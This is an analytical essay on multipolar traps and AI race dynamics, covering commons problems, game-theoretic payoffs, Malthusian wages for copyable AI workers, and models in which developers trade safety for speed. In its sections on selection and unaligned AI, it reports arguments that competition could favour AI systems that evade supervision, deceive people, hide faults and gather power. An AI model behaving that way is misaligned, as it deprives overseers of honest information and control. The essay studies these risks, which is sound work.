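# Multipolar Traps and AI Race Dynamics

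## Multipolar traps and the argument that AI development is one

A multipolar trap is a situation in which several actors, each acting in its own interest, produce a result that all of them dislike and none can escape alone. Arms races and overfishing are the usual examples. Economists and political scientists have studied such situations for decades, chiefly as "the tragedy of the commons" and "the collective action problem". Some writers on artificial intelligence think that frontier developers, the companies and states that build the most capable AI models, are in such a trap. In their view, each developer would prefer to move more slowly and carefully but keeps going fast because the others do. If they are right, good intentions at any one company change little, and proposals such as the 2026 call to slow frontier development need some way to enforce rivals' commitments. Less demanding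 measures might be enough if this view is wrong or only partly right.

Fishing illustrates the mechanism. Suppose ten boats share a bay, and a captain who fishes harder earns an extra 10 this season but destroys 30 worth of future catch. The damage falls evenly on all ten boats, so that captain bears only 3 of it and gains 7 by fishing harder, whatever the other nine do. All ten captains have the same incentive. If they all fish harder, each gains 10 and loses 30, which leaves them 20 worse off than if everyone had held back. A captain who foresees this and holds back alone does even worse, losing 27.

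The trap has four parts: several actors decide separately, each gains privately from defecting, the loss falls on everyone, and nobody has the authority to bind them all. In game theory, defecting means taking the option that benefits oneself and hurts the group. If any one of these four parts were missing, the captains would behave differently. A single owner of the bay would bear the whole loss of 30 and hold back. If there were only two boats, each would bear 15 of the damage it did, more than the 10 it earned, so both would hold back without any agreement. A harbour authority that fined hard fishing 8 would also make the captains hold back.

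In general, if the private gain is g, the total harm is h, and n actors split the harm equally, the trap exists when g is more than h/n but less than h. With g and h fixed, larger groups are easier to trap. Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, credits this point to the economist Thomas Schelling. Frontier AI has few developers, so in this respect it is closer to the example with two boats than the one with ten.

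Real fisheries differ in whether anyone can set and enforce a catch limit, and in the state of their stocks. *Five takeaways from the FAO’s SOFIA Report 2026* (Wyke, 2026) summarizes the latest figures from the UN Food and Agriculture Organization. Worldwide, 62.4% of stocks are at a biologically sustainable level, down from 64.5% in the report two years earlier, though part of the drop comes from changes in method and newly included stocks. All 15 stocks in Antarctic waters are at a sustainable level, compared with 58 of 127 in the Mediterranean and Black Sea. In the United States, where a federal agency tracks 522 stocks and stock complexes, the number on its overfishing list has fallen from 23 to 15, the lowest ever (Cooke, *Number of stocks on NOAA’s overfishing list drops to an all-time low*, 2026).

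This evidence is observational, and regions with weak management also tend to have heavier fishing pressure. Wyke also writes for the Marine Stewardship Council, which certifies sustainable fisheries and so has an interest in concluding that management works. Tuna are a more interesting case because they migrate between national waters, so no single government can protect them. Just over 91% of assessed tuna stocks are nonetheless at sustainable levels, though many small stocks have too little data for a proper assessment. States manage tuna jointly through regional organisations, so competitors can sometimes create the missing authority themselves, without a government above them. It probably helps that the big tuna fisheries are valuable enough to pay for the science and the policing.

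### From the commons to Moloch

The economist Mancur Olson gave the problem a general form in 1965, in *The Logic of Collective Action*. Members of a large group with a common interest often fail to act on it, because each member benefits whether or not he contributes. Olson thought that small groups could do better, and that large ones needed either compulsion or a private reward for those who contribute.

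The better-known version came three years later, in Hardin's *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), which takes its scenario of a pasture open to all from an 1833 pamphlet by William Forster Lloyd. A herdsman who adds one animal gets all the proceeds from its sale, a utility of nearly +1, and bears only a fraction of the −1 from the extra grazing. So he keeps adding animals, and so does everyone else, until the pasture is ruined. Hardin's own subject was population, and he concluded that people must give up the freedom to breed. One can reject that conclusion and keep the analysis. The essay opens with two writers on the nuclear arms race, who had argued that more military science would leave both sides with more power and less security.

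Hardin's case against relying on conscience is the part of his argument that applies most directly to AI. If people who exploit a commons are asked to hold back, those with consciences will do so and the rest will take their place, so in the long run the appeal selects for people who ignore it. Hardin thought listeners would also take the appeal to mean that they are simpletons for standing aside while others help themselves. An AI company that slows down on principle might well worry both about losing its place to less scrupulous rivals and about looking foolish. According to Econlib's encyclopedia entry *The Tragedy of the Commons*, even herdsmen who understand where the grazing leads are generally powerless to prevent it unless something can coerce each of them. Hardin's remedy was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", modelled on taxes and parking meters, which people grumble about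 but accept because a voluntary tax would favour the unscrupulous.

This was too pessimistic about what groups can do for themselves. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed in 1990 that communities can run a commons successfully under certain conditions. Dasdan lists these as small groups, clear boundaries, the capacity to monitor, and sanctions that start light and get heavier. Frontier AI developers are a small group, but it is much less clear whether they could monitor one another.

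The phrase "multipolar trap" is far younger than the idea. Alexander (2014), in *Meditations on Moloch*, used it for a long list of cases in which a society does things that nobody in it wants. The essay appeared on the blog Slate Star Codex on July 30, 2014, and Moloch, the god in its title, comes by way of Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*. Alexander gives fourteen examples. In ten of them the competition is fierce:

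- the prisoner's dilemma itself
- auctions in which people end up paying ten dollars for one
- fish farms that pollute the lake they share
- rats that breed until an island can only just feed them
- employers who would pay more if their rivals did
- couples who both take jobs to outbid other couples for houses near good schools
- farming, which displaced hunting and gathering whether or not it made life better
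- arms races
- cancer
- governments that cut taxes and regulations to attract business

In the other four (education, science, corporate welfare and the US Congress), nobody is eliminated, but a bad arrangement persists because no one can gain by leaving it first. Alexander explains the whole list as competitions that reward one thing, where somebody discovers how to get more of it by giving up something else of value. The others copy this or drop out. In the end their relative positions are about the same, but they have all lost what they gave up. He also gives reasons why traps have not yet destroyed everything of value, such as spare resources, and expects technology to weaken these protections over time.

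Nintil's blog post *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that Alexander seems to assume people are 100% selfish, and says niceness would win if they were only 95% selfish. That depends on how large the harm to others is relative to the private gain. In the bay, a captain who fishes hard nets 7 and costs the other crews 27, so he would have to weigh their losses at about a quarter of his own before restraint felt worthwhile. If he gave their losses a weight of 5%, he would hold back only when the harm to others was more than twenty times his gain. Overfishing cod is unlikely to do that much harm relative to the gain, but an AI disaster might.

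Alexander probably coined the term "multipolar trap." *Multipolar Trap*, an entry on the Second Renaissance forum, traces it to his essay, but only as a best guess, and Alexander uses the phrase in passing, with no sign that he thought it was new. "Multipolar" most likely comes from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, published the same year, which the essay draws on heavily. LessWrong's *Multipolar Scenarios* defines a multipolar scenario as one where no single AI or agent takes over the world. "Multipolar" is therefore a slightly odd label for the AI argument, which starts with many competitors and ends with one.

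The forum entry also criticizes the new name for the collective action problem as unnecessary, and mistakenly describes Alexander's opening illustration as a classic prisoner's dilemma. In the illustration, everyone in a country must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must unite to kill anyone who stops or who fails to enforce the rule. All the citizens hate this arrangement. But if they all stopped one morning, nobody would have a reason to start again, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each of them would.

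### Two games that need different remedies

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose two AI developers, A and B, each choose between a careful pace and a fast one. Higher numbers are better, and A's number comes first.

| | B careful | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
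| **A fast** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful and 5 by going fast. If B goes fast, A gets 0 by being careful and 1 by going fast. A does better by going fast whatever B does, and B faces the same payoffs, so both go fast and get 1 each when they could have had 3 each by both being careful. This outcome is the game's only equilibrium, a set of choices from which no actor gains by changing its own choice alone.

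In another version of the game, going fast against a careful rival brings 2 instead of 5, perhaps because the winner of a careless race ends up with a system it cannot trust. The other payoffs stay the same.

| | B careful | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A fast** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a stag hunt, a game in which cooperating is best if the other side cooperates and defecting is best if it does not. The name comes from Rousseau's hunters, who can catch a stag together or settle for a hare alone. Both-careful and both-fast are now equilibria, and which one the players reach depends on whether they trust each other. If A thinks B will be careful with probability p, A's expected payoff is 3p from being careful and 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, from going fast, so being careful is better when p is above one half. If the payoff for going fast alone rises from 2 to 2.5,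 p must be above two thirds.

The stag hunters need assurance, such as inspections or a public schedule, that raises p above the threshold. They don't need punishment, because neither side wants to cheat a partner who is keeping the deal. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same assurance achieves nothing, because A learns that B will be careful and goes fast for the 5. Enforcement has to change the payoffs, and any penalty above 2 on going fast is enough. With a penalty of 3, going fast earns A only 2 against a careful rival and −2 against a fast one, so care is better in both cases. But someone has to be strong enough to impose the penalty, and there may be no one who can impose it on rival states.

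So it matters which game the players are in, and real cases can be hard to classify. Dasdan notes that in 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis analysed the arming of rival states as both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt. Alexander's list also includes both games. His scientists are in a stag hunt because they would adopt better statistical methods if all the others did, while his sweatshop owners are in a prisoner's dilemma because they would undercut a rival who raised wages.

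Repetition can sometimes sustain cooperation without an enforcer. Suppose A and B play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and each threatens to go fast forever once the other has cheated. A side that cheats then gains 2 once (5 instead of 3) and loses 2 in every later round (1 instead of 3). Cooperation can hold as long as each side values the next round at least half as much as the present one. Cheating must also be visible, and there must be later rounds. Someone who believes that the first developer to reach a certain level of AI wins for good does not expect later rounds.

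### The argument about AI, step by step

The argument that AI development is a trap runs together several claims that need different kinds of evidence. In order, they are:

1. Competitors multiply and spend everything on competing. This is Malthusian competition, in which the number of competitors grows until each earns only what it needs to survive. AI could bring it about because copying a digital worker is much cheaper than raising a human one. Profits and wages that sink towards bare running costs as entry gets cheaper would support the claim. Lasting profits would undermine it, and so would firms that go on paying for things that do not help them compete.

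2. Being first pays more than being careful. AI would then be an innovation race, a contest to develop a technology first, where the reward depends on finishing ahead of rivals. Developers who cut testing short to beat a competitor's launch are evidence for this. Followers who catch up cheaply and earn nearly as much are evidence against it, as are customers who pay extra for reliability.

3. Leaders buy up the scarce inputs. Resource monopolisation means that one actor controls so much of an input, such as chips or electricity, that rivals cannot compete. A rising share of the world's computing power in one company's hands would count in favour, especially if rivals dropped out for want of it. New chip suppliers would count against, and so would methods that get the same capability from less hardware.

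4. So one winner takes nearly everything. In a winner-takes-all contest the best competitor gets nearly the whole reward even if its margin is small. The evidence to look for is a lead that widens with time. If the lead keeps changing hands, or several developers stay within months of one another, the claim is in trouble.

5. So nobody dares slow down, although a disaster would hurt all. The best support would be developers who turn down a slower pace that they would accept if rivals joined them. A developer that slowed alone and kept its place would be strong evidence against, and so would a group of rivals that slowed together and stuck to it. What companies say about their own motives is weaker evidence either way, since a company that wants to race has good reason to say that its rivals leave it no choice.

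Some of these claims can hold without the others. Competitors cannot multiply endlessly if a monopoly over inputs keeps newcomers from getting chips. Both claims could still be true at different levels if a few companies owned the hardware and millions of copied AI workers competed for time on it. A race to be first does not need a permanent winner, since a company might take most of the profit from a new model for six months and then lose the lead. Developers can also be afraid of slowing down when nobody stands to win everything. In the prisoner's dilemma above, going fast alone brings only 5 instead of 3, and both developers still race. And even in a winner-takes-all contest, a developer with a long lead does not have to rush.

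The disaster in the last step also differs from overgrazing. A herdsman bears only a fraction of the damage he does, and that fraction shrinks as the number of herdsmen grows. Shared disaster risk, the risk that one developer's AI causes harm that falls on every competitor, is not divided this way. If the harm is extinction, the developer responsible loses everything, however many others do too. Fear should therefore restrain AI developers more than it restrains herdsmen. That fear could lose its effect if a developer believes a rival will run the same risk regardless, because holding back would then remove only part of the danger and give up the prize.

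The five steps do not settle how bad things would get. AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from destructive multi-agent dynamics* (2024) sets out a general form of the argument, in which advanced AI threatens human survival by creating or worsening situations that compel agents to act against their own interests. In one example, competition pushes companies that use pesticides to search with AI for products that work better and whose harms are harder to trace to the company. That harm would fall far short of extinction, and AI Impacts concedes that it knows of no case where such dynamics have had so bad an outcome. It adds that AI might ease some traps. Racing is attractive partly because nobody knows who will win, so better information about who is ahead could give those behind less reason to race.

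Dasdan takes the trap more seriously and specifies when it exists. He lists five conditions for what he calls a structural tragedy: several independent actors, a choice between two options that affects the others, a higher payoff from defecting whatever the others do, mutual defection that leaves everyone worse off than mutual cooperation, and barriers to enforcement. On a heuristic index of severity, he ranks the governance of transformative AI above climate change, nuclear weapons and bank runs. The scores are his own assessments, so the ranking is only an organised judgement. The payoff conditions are the valuable part, because AI development has this structure only if they hold. If defecting is not always the better choice, the developers may be in a stag hunt, and assurance that others will cooperate could be enough. And if a developer expects great benefits from AI and thinks the danger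 is small, it may prefer a world where everyone races to one where everyone is careful, which game theorists call Deadlock. Such a developer is not in a trap and would not want a verified agreement to slow down.

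## Malthusian competition when workers can be copied

The idea that competitors multiply until each earns only enough to survive comes from the English economist Thomas Robert Malthus. *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025) traces the phrase "Malthusian trap" to his *Essay on the Principle of Population* of 1798. When wages are above what a family needs to live on, people marry younger and more of their children survive. Some twenty years later, more workers share the same land, each extra worker adds less to the harvest, and wages fall. If wages drop below subsistence, hunger, disease and later marriage shrink the population again. A better plough therefore raises living standards only until the population grows, after which the land supports more people who are about as poor as before.

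Malthusian competition depends on whether output or population grows faster. Over the last two centuries, output has grown faster than population in most of the world, partly because richer people began to have fewer children. Fertility in advanced economies is now below two children per woman, as Nintil points out in reply to Alexander. Even parents who want the largest possible family need nine months for each child and about eighteen years to raise it.

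Once a company has trained a program that can do an accountant's work, it can start a thousand copies in an afternoon if it has the computers to run them, whereas a new human accountant takes years to raise and train. Suppose the hourly wage for a job is 100/N dollars when N copies are doing it, and each copy costs $1 an hour to run. With 10 copies, each earns $10 an hour and makes a profit of $9, so companies start more. They stop adding copies at 100, when each earns exactly what it costs to run. If engineers then halve the running cost, the copies are briefly profitable again, until there are 200 of them and each earns only the 50 cents an hour it now costs. A person who needs $15 an hour could live on this job only while six or fewer workers were doing it.

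Customers in this example always spend $100 an hour in total, but real customers might want far more accounting if it became cheap. That would raise the number of copies but not their pay, because entry still continues until the wage equals the running cost. A shortage of computers would raise the pay. If the computer that runs a copy could earn $4 an hour doing something else, its owner will want $5 an hour in all, so entry stops at 20 copies. The economist Pascual Restrepo derives a general version of this result in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). He finds that once computers can do all economically valuable work, wages converge to the opportunity cost of the computing needed to do the same work, meaning what that computing could earn elsewhere. That wage could be very low or decent, depending on how scarce computing is.

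### Hanson's model of wages and growth

Around the turn of the century, the economist Robin Hanson added copyable workers to a standard growth model in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. In his model, output depends on labour, ordinary computers, other capital and the general level of technology. Labour is the sum of human workers and the machines that can replace them.

While computers are expensive, a machine worker costs more than it would earn, so nobody builds one. Human wages are then proportional to output per person and rise as the economy grows. Cheaper computers help human workers in this phase because they do jobs that make human work more valuable. Eventually a machine worker becomes cheap enough to pay for itself. Investors can now use a computer for ordinary tasks or to replace a human worker, and they move money between the two uses until the returns are equal. From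 that point the wage follows the price of computers. If the price halves every two years and interest rates stay constant, the wage also halves every two years.

The growth rate of output in the model is

g = (a + αh + γc) / (1 − β − γ)

where a is the growth rate of general technology, h that of the human population, and c the rate at which computers get cheaper. The weights α, β and γ measure how much output depends on human labour, other capital and computers. Hanson sets a at 1% and h at 1.5%, and a price that halves every two years makes c about 35%. The weights are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.02. When machines can replace people, the 0.25 moves from human labour to computers, so that α is zero and γ is 0.27.

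| | Before machines replace labour | After |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of output | 4.3% a year | 45% a year |
| Time for output to double | 16 years | 18 months |
| Human wages | rise with output per person | halve every two years |

The number of workers, nearly all of them machines, grows about 80% a year on the same measure, faster than output. As in Malthus's model, output per worker therefore falls, here as fast as computer prices, even though the economy is growing ten times faster than before.

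If humans keep a constant share of all capital, their income from it grows at 45% a year even as their wages disappear. *What the Future Holds*, a blog post that restates Hanson's view in plainer language, describes humans who consume well above subsistence and are vastly outnumbered by machines that earn only enough to cover their upkeep. Someone who owns nothing and lives from work would get none of this capital income. In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom compares such people to horses, whose US population fell from about 26 million in 1915 to 2 million by the early 1950s. *Could A Similar Fate Befall The Human Species?*, which reprints part of that passage, makes an exception for work that customers prefer a human to do, as some people now pay extra for handcrafted goods. If Hanson's model gives such exclusively human jobs a weight of 0.05, output doubles every 27 months instead of every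 18, and human wages rise with it.

Hanson assumes that new machines appear instantly and never wear out, and that their number can grow as fast as the demand for labour. Chip factories and power stations take years to build, so his growth rates are probably too high for any early period. He also cites his own projection from historical trends, in which the world economy would start doubling every one or two years around 2025, with large uncertainty. It still takes decades to double. But rising wages today are only weak evidence against him, because in his model wages can rise for a long time before they fall. The fall could also be quick, since in a version of the model with many types of job, machines might go from doing 25% of them to 75% in four years.

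Later models agree more about growth than about wages. In *AGI Scenarios*, wages stay high until automation passes a threshold and then drop sharply, even though some tasks still need people. Trammell and Korinek find that full automation could raise or lower wages, depending on whether doubling all inputs yields more or less than double the output, how much production relies on natural resources, and which inputs new technology favours. *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* reaches a similar conclusion. As a hypothetical example, if output grows a hundredfold while labour's share of it drops from 60% to 1%, total wages still rise by two thirds. If the share drops to 0.1%, they fall by more than 80%. The Malthusian claim that copying must push human wages to subsistence is therefore too strong. The claim is firmer for the wages of the copies themselves, since more copies can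 be made whenever they would be profitable.

Earning only enough to pay for their electricity would harm the copies only if they can feel. Bostrom and Hanson were thinking largely of emulations, computer simulations of particular human brains, which might well have experiences. In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, an excerpt from *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) asks whether such a worker would suffer or enjoy the work, and warns against answering by imagining how we would feel in its place.

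### What competition selects for

Malthus explains why Alexander's island rats end up hungry, but not why they stop making art. Nintil rightly treats the loss of art as a separate, evolutionary claim, in which rats that spend time on art leave slightly fewer descendants than rats that spend it looking for food, until no artists are left after enough generations.

Small differences in growth rate can produce large differences in size if they compound. Suppose two groups of AI workers start out equal. One puts everything it earns into growth and doubles every year. The other spends a little on things it values for their own sake and grows 1.9-fold. The ratio of the second group to the first shrinks by 5% each year, so after 50 years it is 0.95^50, or about 0.077. The second group then has about 7% of the total, and after a century about 0.6%.

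Although its share shrinks, the second group is more than 80 trillion times its original size after 50 years. It is in danger only if both groups need the same limited resources, so that its numbers fall as its share does, or if the larger group uses its size to take what the smaller one has. Early on, the second group also has plenty to bargain with if it foresees its shrinking share, since it still has 44% of the total after five years.

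Bostrom made the selection argument in "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), which asks what would happen to activities such as humour, love, games and art if digital minds that can copy themselves competed without restraint. These activities may have survived in humans partly because they advertised health and talent. Minds that could prove their abilities more easily would have no competitive use for them. Consciousness might also disappear if minds handed over more and more of their work to specialised, unconscious modules that did it better. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes the extreme case as a "Disneyland without children", a society full of technical wonders with nobody to enjoy them. He thought that preventing this might require a single authority able to limit competition everywhere.

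Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, applied the argument to more ordinary AI systems in "Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans" (2023). Natural selection requires variation, traits that carry over from one generation to the next, and differences in how well those traits spread. AI systems can meet these conditions without reproducing, because developers build new systems from old ones, imitate each other's successes and retire what fails. Hendrycks expects competing companies and armed forces to favour systems that act with less human supervision, and eventually ones that deceive people and gather power where that helps the systems spread. He suggests shaping the systems' motives, limiting what they can do, and building institutions that reward cooperation.

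People do much of the selecting here, which might be reassuring if they could see all of a system's faults. Breeders who turned wolves into dogs that like people could see whether a dog bit. Customers can drop an assistant for lying only if they notice the lies, so selection may favour a system that hides its faults as much as one that has none. Training can have a similar effect, as in El and Zou's *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), where language models competed for audiences.

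### Owners that institutions no longer need

Hanson's prosperous humans live on their capital, so they depend on courts, governments and companies continuing to respect their ownership. In "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues question whether that respect would last. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they needed people to function. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and companies need employees and customers. People can withhold what they provide by striking, emigrating or refusing to fight, which gives weight to their votes and complaints.

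If AI systems do the work, a government could raise its revenue from companies that employ almost nobody and keep order without many police. People could lose influence this way without any AI seizing power. Each replacement of a person might make sense on its own, and a country or company that refused would fall behind. Losses of influence in one area could also spread to another. For example, companies with great wealth and few employees might lobby for rules that suit automated firms, and voters with less economic weight would find those rules harder to reverse.

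States that live on oil revenue are a rough precedent, since they need less from their citizens. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, while several Gulf monarchies provide generously for their citizens but give them little say in government. Good institutions may therefore last if they are in place beforehand. But Norway still depends on Norwegians to run its hospitals and army. Full automation would remove that dependence too, so it is hard to know how far the comparison applies.

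### Why the trap has not closed so far

The Malthusian argument needs free entry, differences that copies inherit, and no lasting surplus. Free entry is the easiest to doubt. In the example above, the 100 copies earn nothing beyond their costs because anyone can start another. A company that alone owned the program would run a single copy, collect $100 an hour and keep $99. Only someone with the program and the computers can make copies cheaply, so competition could end with one rich owner instead of many poor competitors. *Moloch Hasn't Won*, another reply to Alexander, lists economists' conditions for perfect competition, which pushes prices down to cost: many buyers and sellers, identical products, free entry and exit, full information and no barriers to trade. Few markets come close, and most employers pay more than the legal minimum. The post concedes that such observations would not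 hold against a very powerful AI.

Digital copying makes inheritance more reliable than it is in business. Nintil objects to comparing companies with organisms because people design companies, learn from rivals and can prepare for a shortage before it arrives. A company that adopts a rival's method survives, whereas an animal with the wrong genes would die. It is less clear whether this objection applies to AI workers. A successful copy can pass on everything it has learned, but perfect copies are identical, and selection requires variation. An owner who checked every copy against the original could keep its values fixed for as long as they wished. The variation would then have to come from competition between owners.

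As for surplus, Alexander's explanation is that humanity is living through a lucky period. He compares it to a dead whale that sinks to the sea floor, where the first animals to arrive have more food than they can eat until the others find it. People can afford art and philosophy while resources grow faster than population. He also gives three other reasons why competition has not yet consumed everything:

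- Physical limits make some cruelty unprofitable. Workers who never eat or sleep produce little, and nobody can have a hundred children a year.
- Companies and politicians compete partly by giving people what they want. A coffee grower has to please customers and attract workers.
- People coordinate, through governments and also through customs, professions and friendships.

Coordination is the only restraint on competition that Alexander trusts to last, and copyable workers show why the others could fail. These workers can work all night, and their numbers aren't limited by human reproduction. New copies appear wherever there is a profit, which uses up the surplus. Once a robot can pick coffee, the grower no longer has to attract human pickers. Kulveit and colleagues worry that whole societies could stop needing people in the same way.

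Physical limits may have protected people less than Alexander supposes, even in the past. He cites a historian who thought slavery in the American South was economically inefficient, but Nintil answers that the economic historian Robert Fogel found otherwise, and takes Fogel's view to be the consensus. If Fogel is right, competition would not have ended slavery by itself. Americans ended it through war and law, with enormous losses, even though it was profitable. This supports the case for coordination and shows that people can give up a competitive advantage they consider wrong.

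### Can patient agents keep their values?

Another reply is that competition can be fierce without destroying values. Suppose the slower-growing group of AI workers cares about art but doesn't mind when the art is made. It can put everything into growth for 50 years, keep half of the total, and then spend that half on art. Carl Shulman made a similar argument about space colonisation in 2012, in "Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading". Anyone with long-term goals, good or bad, has reason to save, expand and defend themselves in the meantime, so selection for those habits need not favour bad goals.

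*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) states the idea more precisely. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI (one whose goals differ from ours) could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that gains them a similar amount of "flexible influence". Flexible influence means resources and power they can later use for any purpose. The name comes from a proof about games such as Hex, in which the first player could copy any winning strategy the second player had. Christiano proposes examining the assumption and, where possible, making it true.

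Impatience is a smaller problem for this reply than it looks. If the art lovers spend half of their resources at the start and let the rest double every year, their share of the total falls to a third and stays there however long the competition lasts. Christiano treats caring less about the long term as this kind of one-time disadvantage. In the comments on Christiano's post, Wei Dai calls this too glib, because people might conclude on reflection that the long term mattered most, after they had already lost much of what they could have had.

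Anything that slows growth every year is far more damaging. People who want to see their children grow up cannot wait 50 years to have them, and humans always need food, clean air and a habitable planet, while their AI competitors might need none of these. Christiano's reply also works only if people have AI systems that are as capable as the unaligned ones and do what their owners want. If making an AI trustworthy slows its growth from 2-fold to 1.9-fold a year, its owners are back to 7% after 50 years. Wei Dai also doubts that people could copy a strategy too complex for them to understand. Christiano answers that they would not have to understand it, because their own AI would know as much as any rival's about which resources are useful.

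People may also fail to use the strategy they have. Christiano worries that some will hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time. A strategy that preserves everyone's share of resources also does nothing for people who have none. And a small group can't always copy a large one, since a chip factory costs billions no matter who builds it.

Competition puts particular pressure on safety work because a developer can't postpone it until after winning, as it could with spending on art. It has to test a dangerous system before running it, and a rival that skips the tests can run its own system sooner.

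## Race models in which developers give up safety for speed

Whether a developer skips its tests depends on how much it gains by finishing sooner. Economists studied that gain in models of firms competing for a patent long before anyone applied such models to AI.

In *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979), each firm pays for research once, at the start. A firm that pays more is more likely to make the discovery in any given month, and the first to make it gets the whole prize. Loury finds that each firm spends too much, because it ignores that some of its gain comes from lowering its rivals' chances. Too many firms also enter. Suppose a prize is worth 100 and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. Two firms would spend 25 each, five would spend 16 each and ten would spend 9 each, so the total rises from 50 to 80 to 90. If all the firms halved their spending,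 each would have the same chance of winning as before. The example leaves out the one benefit of this spending, which is that the invention arrives sooner.

In 1980 Lee and Wilde changed one assumption in Loury's model, having firms pay month by month until one of them succeeds. In their version each firm works faster when it has more rivals, whereas in Loury's it spends less. Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, notes that the two results conflict less than they seem to, because a firm that pays more per month may pay for fewer months.

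Neither model has leaders or laggards, because a firm's chance of success depends only on its present effort, not on its past work. Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, let progress accumulate and found that the winner often behaves as if it had no rival. The laggard gives up because the leader could credibly outdo any effort it made. Whether a lead is large enough to have this effect depends on distance, and also on how much each firm values the prize, how patient it is and how efficiently it makes progress. When they added luck, in *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), the leader worked harder than the follower, and effort rose as the gap narrowed.

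A firm that hurries in these models wastes its own money. With AI, it might also endanger everyone else.

### Racing to the Precipice

In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), n teams compete to build the first AI by giving up safety instead of by spending money. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the first AI, which works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

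A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. The difference between the first two payoffs, e, is the winner's advantage, which Armstrong and colleagues call "enmity". At e = 1 the winner takes everything, and a rival's success is as bad for the other teams as a disaster. A larger μ makes capability matter more relative to recklessness. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score. That is enough to outweigh any difference in capability if μ is 0.5, but often not if μ is 4.

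Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. They all choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to it and a rival's win is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se and the team gains εse/μ. But it would have won anyway 1/n of the time, and in those cases its AI is now riskier by ε, which costs it ε/n. It stops cutting when the gain equals the cost, at

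s = μ / (en)

or at 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, safety is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. Extra rivals make each team less likely to win, and therefore less likely to suffer from its own carelessness, while the benefit of a small gain in speed stays the same. Halving the winner's advantage in the two-team case makes both teams completely safe.

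If each team knows only its own capability x, the same balancing gives s = x / (en − e + 1), again capped at 1. Stronger teams are more careful because they will probably win anyway.

When everybody knows everybody's capability, what matters is the leader's margin over the second team, Δ. Suppose the leader chooses safety s. The second team can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which would give it a payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e). Overtaking therefore pays whenever s is above Δ/e, and the leader keeps its safety down to

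s = Δ / e

A leader with a margin of 0.3 runs a 70% risk of disaster in a winner-takes-all race and a 40% risk when e = 0.5. Once the margin is as large as e, the leader can be completely safe.

The formulas give the following chances of disaster when the winner takes everything:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
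| Two teams, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, μ = 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| Five teams, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Information raises the risk because it lets teams tell when cutting corners on safety would help them win. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners if it is weak, and a weak team wins only when all the others are weaker still, which is rare if μ is large. When capabilities are public, even a very strong leader cuts corners if the second team is close behind. This happens much more often.

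In some exceptions, making capabilities public lowers the risk. With two teams and both e and μ at 0.5, the risk is 78% when each team knows only its own capability and 67% when capabilities are public. This is because a team that cares less about winning may be content to stay behind once it knows it is behind. Extra teams can also reduce the risk slightly when capabilities are private and talent matters a lot.

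In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought the first column effectively described AI researchers' situation, because nobody knew how hard AI would be or which methods would work. Frontier developers now publish test scores for their models, so their situation is probably closer to the last column. Armstrong and colleagues mostly suggest reducing enmity between teams (e) and the number of teams (n), by having rivals build trust, share discoveries or merge. They also suggest that funders favour technical approaches in which taking risks gains little.

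### When the better team can lose

In this model the highest score wins for certain, however small the margin. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. Two states compete, and one whose score is higher by d wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−md))

where m is the "decisiveness" of the race. If the margin is 0.1, the leader wins 52% of the time when m is 1, 73% when m is 10 and 99% when m is 50. As m grows without limit, the model becomes the one in *Racing to the Precipice*.

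Decisive races are usually more dangerous, because dropping a precaution raises a state's chance of winning by more. Whether public capabilities are safer than private ones also depends on decisiveness, m. In an example with e = 0.9 and μ = 1.44, they are safer when m is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is above. In a race that depends heavily on luck, a state gains little by cutting corners against a close rival, and one that learns it is far behind has less reason to gamble. Publishing capabilities could make a race safer early in a technology's development and more dangerous near the end.

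Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which either state, not just the winner, can cause a disaster, for instance through a failed test. Both states then take less care, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own caution. This case seems closer to AI, where several developers train and test powerful systems at the same time.

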